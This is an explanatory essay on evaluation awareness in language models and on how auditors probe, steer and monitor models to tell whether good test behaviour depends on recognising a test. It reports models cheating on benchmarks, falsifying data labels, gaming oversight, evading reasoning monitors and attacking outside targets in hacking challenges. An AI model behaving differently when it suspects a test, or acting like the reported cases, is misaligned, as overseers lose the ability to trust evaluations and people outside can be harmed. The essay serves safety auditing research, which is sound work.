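A test can be useless if a model behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess one frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it might be in a test.

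Almost anything can be an evaluation cue, unlike a feature such as sex, which is a single field on a form. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) defines a model as evaluation-aware if its behaviour varies with information that correlates with testing, such as regularities in how testers write prompts. The model may have learned habits that break down outside test-like prompts, or it may pursue different objectives when it thinks it is being tested. Changing the cue can change the behaviour in either case, so an auditor can't determine which explanation is right by editing prompts.

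### Changing the prompt

The simplest experiment changes the cues and keeps the task the same. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* tested 35 open models on 200 harmful requests, each in its original form and with four different framings. Another language model judged whether each model complied.

| Framing | Average compliance | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original request | 18.0% | |
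| "This is a real situation" | 12.2% | −5.8 |
| "A grader will assess your response" | 13.2% | −4.8 |

Both framings made the models more cautious. An auditor who compared only the "real" and "graded" versions would have found an average difference of one percentage point and might have concluded that mentioning a grader has little effect.

Averages across models can hide effects too. Calling the situation hypothetical raised Qwen2-7B's compliance by 30 points but barely changed the average over all 35 models. The scoring method also made a large difference. The judge found significant effects in 21 of the 140 combinations of model and framing, while a keyword search found only one.

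Removing cues is harder than adding them, because the auditor has to know what they are. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) examined models with fewer than 14 billion parameters. The smaller ones responded mainly to a few phrases, which an auditor could delete. Models closer to 12 billion parameters referred more often in their reasoning to the evaluation itself and to benchmarks they had memorised. Deleting a phrase won't remove the cue if the model recognises the whole task.

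Adding a cue reveals little when the model already rarely cheats without it. When peralice added a line about a benchmark, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated much less in one environment. In almost every other environment in peralice's benchmark, the model hardly ever cheated even without the line, so the rate could not have fallen much further. The model may have already recognised those environments as tests. Consistent with this, it did cheat on a task with accidental flaws instead of a planted temptation, taken from another benchmark, but one task is weak evidence.

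Auditors can also build tests from real work. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. It kept each conversation up to the final turn, had the new model produce that turn, and used another model to simulate software tools' responses. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, in 34 runs by GPT-6 Astra and 73 by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

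The replay was realistic but not perfect. When a judge model saw a replayed Astra run beside the original, it picked the replay as the real one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible evaluation in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic.

OpenAI then left out every task on which either model showed such awareness in its reasoning. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is good evidence that stated awareness doesn't explain Astra's advantage, but unstated awareness might.

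### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so an auditor can search it for remarks about tests. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found such remarks in 50.6% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at the highest reasoning setting. In one of Apollo's simulated tasks, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports that Apollo still did not regard low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because the model showed so much awareness of being tested and the testing period was short.

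A model may remark that it is being tested without acting on that. OpenAI therefore uses a narrower category, *oversight gaming*, for cases in which the model acts on its reasoning about grading or monitoring in a way that undermines what the evaluation was supposed to measure. Another model reads the reasoning and judges whether this happened. OpenAI acknowledges that this judgement is "necessarily not causal".

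Anthropic's figure of 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2 has the same limitation. According to cheema, the figure rose from 32% for Claude Opus 5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1, so awareness may contribute to more of the models' choices.

Reading a model's reasoning may also become less reliable. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. Mowshowitz expects future versions to be aware of evaluations all the time unless OpenAI changes course. If models learn to keep such thoughts out of their written reasoning, fewer remarks about tests would not show that the models are less aware of being tested.

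Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. The UK's AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often reasoned about whether the environment was simulated.

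If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes that its environment is simulated, these results overstate the danger. But the institute notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of their real environment as simulated before they overstepped their instructions. A model that misbehaves only when it believes it is in a simulation is therefore safe only if it can reliably tell simulations from real environments.

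### Probing activations

A *probe* is a simple classifier that tries to read a piece of information from a network's activations. Heidari and colleagues built theirs from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the model was supposedly talking to a real user or to an AI evaluator. For each layer, they calculated the average difference in activations,

v = (1/16) · Σ<sub>i</sub> [a(real user<sub>i</sub>) − a(evaluator<sub>i</sub>)],

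and scored new prompts by how far their activations pointed in this direction. They then tested whether the score separated real conversations from questions in an honesty benchmark.

The usual measure of success is the *AUROC*, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen test prompt as more test-like than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Heidari and colleagues found an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer in each of the six open models they studied, though at some other layers the probe did worse than guessing.

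The same models seldom mentioned a test. Heidari and colleagues sampled 3,000 answers per model to questions from the honesty benchmark, and a judge found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. The probe's score for a prompt barely predicted whether the model would mention a test. The rank correlation between the two was at most 0.19 in absolute value, and for most models it was no stronger than the correlation for random directions.

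This weakens OpenAI's method of excluding tasks where a model mentioned an evaluation. If frontier models resemble these open models, the remaining tasks could include many that the model internally represented as tests.

Rewriting prompts can create a similar false impression. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* also describes an experiment in which models judged whether prompts came from testing or deployment. Gemma2-9B-Instruct's accuracy fell from 57.5% on the original prompts to 33.8% on rewritten ones, but a probe trained on the originals kept an AUROC of at least 0.98. An auditor who only asked the model could have wrongly concluded that rewriting had removed the cue.

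A successful probe doesn't prove that the model has recognised a test, because the probe may be detecting the distinctive format of benchmark questions. In the same work, the models' own judgements became much less accurate on 5,733 prompts that varied format and context separately. Gemma2-9B-Instruct's AUROC fell from 0.676 to 0.508, because it had been recognising the benchmark format rather than the purpose of the prompt. Earlier work by Devbunova found that probes trained in the standard way can make the same mistake.

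A probe can't show that the model acts on the information either. Across the 37 open models, the strength of the internal signal did not correlate significantly with how well a model could sort transcripts into tests and real use. Models that were better at sorting transcripts were less affected by how a harmful request was framed (a rank correlation of −0.79). So an auditor can't use a model's ability to recognise tests as a measure of how much its behaviour relies on evaluation cues.

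### Suppressing recognition

Researchers can test whether recognition affects behaviour by *steering* the model, which means adding a multiple of a direction such as v to its activations while it runs. Steering towards "evaluator" should strengthen recognition, and steering towards "real user" should suppress it.

When Heidari and colleagues steered four models towards "evaluator", three of them mentioned tests more, and the judge's average score rose by up to 0.2, 0.7 and 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The fourth, Qwen3-32B, responded erratically. An auditor would need to steer towards "real user" instead, but doing so did not consistently lower the score, probably because it was already close to zero.

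Suppression can have a larger effect in a model that often mentions tests. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* quotes an experiment by Abdelnabi and Salem in which QwQ-32B showed awareness of being evaluated in 17.8% of its answers. Steering raised this to 58.0% in one direction and lowered it to 0.8% in the other.

Fewer remarks about tests would not by themselves show that behaviour had changed, but the same work also reports a change in behaviour in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Steering the model at three layers changed the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, while steering in random directions had no such effect. The model became safer when steered towards "deployment" and less safe when steered towards "evaluation", which is the opposite of the usual worry that models behave more safely when they detect an evaluation.

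Steering a single layer had almost no effect on how well three other models detected tests. Because the models were different, we can't tell whether the number of layers steered was the reason. But a null result from steering one layer would be weak evidence anyway, since self-repair in later layers could restore what the auditor had suppressed.

The clearest result from a developer's own safety testing is still the one Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, which Hobbhahn described. The model misbehaved more when Anthropic suppressed certain internal directions, so some of its good behaviour had depended on whatever those directions represented.

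For later models, published figures on awareness are easier to find than estimates of its effect, a complaint cheema makes about the Mythos 5.2 system card. OpenAI's rates of oversight gaming for GPT-6 Astra don't estimate that effect either, because they are based on a monitor's reading of the model's reasoning.

### When good values would have been enough

Suppose the auditor perfectly suppresses the model's recognition that it is being tested, and its behaviour doesn't change. The model may still have behaved well originally because it recognised the test. If its values would have been enough without that recognition, it would also behave well after suppression.

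| Why the model behaves well in the test | Ordinary test | Recognition suppressed | Deployment without cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its values | Good | Good | Good |
| Recognition, with its values in reserve | Good | Good | Good |
| Recognition alone | Good | Bad | Bad |

The experiment identifies the model in the bottom row but can't distinguish between the other two. This doesn't matter if the auditor only wants to predict how the model will behave in deployment on similar tasks, because both will behave well. The test with the cue suppressed predicts deployment behavior better than the ordinary test, because it shows what the model does without the cue.

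The null result is not enough to explain why the model behaved well. A developer who attributed the good behavior to the model's values would be right about the top row but wrong about the middle row.

This mistake can lead to bad predictions later. Suppose the developer tests the model on a new kind of task for which its values are too weak. The model in the top row will misbehave in an ordinary test, so the developer will find the problem, but the model in the middle row will recognise the test and behave well, then misbehave in deployment. The developer would therefore have to repeat the suppression experiment for each new kind of task.

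Some experiments build the but-for test into their definition of "use". In a 2025 Anthropic study, researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. They counted the hint as used only if the model chose the suggested answer with the hint and a different answer without it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only about a quarter of the cases where the model used it.

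This design suited the researchers' purpose, because they needed clear cases in which the hint had changed the model's answer. But it leaves out every question on which the model would have chosen the suggested answer anyway, including any on which it copied the hint. An auditor who applied the same criterion to evaluation cues would miss all redundant use of them. Oversight gaming is broader in this respect, because a run can qualify even if the model would have behaved the same way without thinking about oversight.

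An invented example shows how much the two kinds of count can differ. Suppose a model recognises a test in 60 of 100 runs and always behaves well when it does. Suppose also that its values alone would make it behave well in 90% of runs, whether or not it recognises the test.

| Out of 100 runs | Values are enough | Values are not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises the test | 54 good | 6 good |
| Does not recognise it | 36 good | 4 bad |

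Suppressing recognition changes only the 6 runs in the top right, so good behaviour falls from 96% to 90%. In the 54 runs where both factors were present, we can't tell from the outputs which one produced the good behaviour. Recognition may therefore have contributed to good behaviour in anywhere from 6 to 60 runs. Similarly, a judge could link awareness to a choice in 43% of transcripts even if suppressing that awareness would change the choice in far fewer.

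The 6-point fall also means that the rate of bad behaviour more than doubles, from 4% to 10%. An auditor who reports only the share of good runs could make a large increase in misbehaviour look minor.

To investigate the 54 runs, the auditor would need a joint intervention that suppresses recognition while holding the components responsible for the model's values at their normal activity. In the two-cause case, behaviour would then get worse if recognition had been causing the good behaviour and the values had been inactive. This intervention is much harder than suppressing recognition alone, because the auditor also has to find the components responsible for the values, and "good values" may not correspond to any small set of components.

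### Reasons to doubt a null result

Even the modest conclusion that the model didn't need the cue on these tasks depends on the auditor having suppressed the model's recognition of it. Other representations of the cue may survive. Heidari and colleagues list as a limitation that they used a single direction at one layer at a time. A model may also separately represent a benchmark's format, its memory of particular questions and its suspicion of an odd scenario. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* reports that only one of the 15 correlations between six measures of awareness was significant, so suppressing one kind of awareness may be little evidence that the others are suppressed too.

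An auditor can partly check whether steering removed the cue by training a new linear probe on the steered model's activations. If the probe can still separate tests from ordinary use, the cue has survived. The training prompts need to vary format and context separately, or the probe may detect only the format. If the probe fails, the cue might still survive in a form that a linear probe can't read.

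Directions also change during training, so an auditor can't assume that one fitted to an earlier version of a model will work on a later one. Heidari and colleagues compared stages of training in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo3 model. The direction in the base model had a similarity of only 0.72 to the direction after the first round of fine-tuning, where 1 means identical. Later rounds hardly changed it, with similarities of at least 0.998.

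Suppression can also disturb the model in other ways. Strong steering made Qwen3-32B return empty answers. An empty answer contains no misbehaviour, so an auditor who counted it as good behaviour would underestimate the effect of suppression. Steering could also increase misbehaviour for reasons unrelated to tests. In the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, for example, the model might comply with more harmful requests because steering made it less alert to fake or suspicious content. Auditors can compare the result with that of random directions of the same size and check that the model still does ordinary tasks normally. Neither check rules out this explanation, because a random direction wouldn't make the model less suspicious.

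Serious misbehaviour is often so rare that an audit can easily miss a large relative change in its rate. GPT-6 Astra falsified labels in 0.17% of runs in Apollo's task. To have an 80% chance of detecting that suppression had doubled this rate, an auditor would need about 14,000 runs with suppression and the same number without it. Apollo used 10,000 runs, which is already a large sample for safety testing.

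Finally, the tested tasks may not cover deployment. The experiment shows how the model behaves on the auditor's tasks when it doesn't recognise the evaluation, but its values may be weaker on other tasks. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* argues more generally that if a model can choose its behaviour based on evaluation cues, a finite set of tests can't determine what it will do elsewhere. Developers acknowledge this limit in their own work. OpenAI warns that zero attacks in one of its tests does not show that GPT-6 Astra would respect every boundary in real use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes, and that some misalignment may appear only in contexts that are hard to find.
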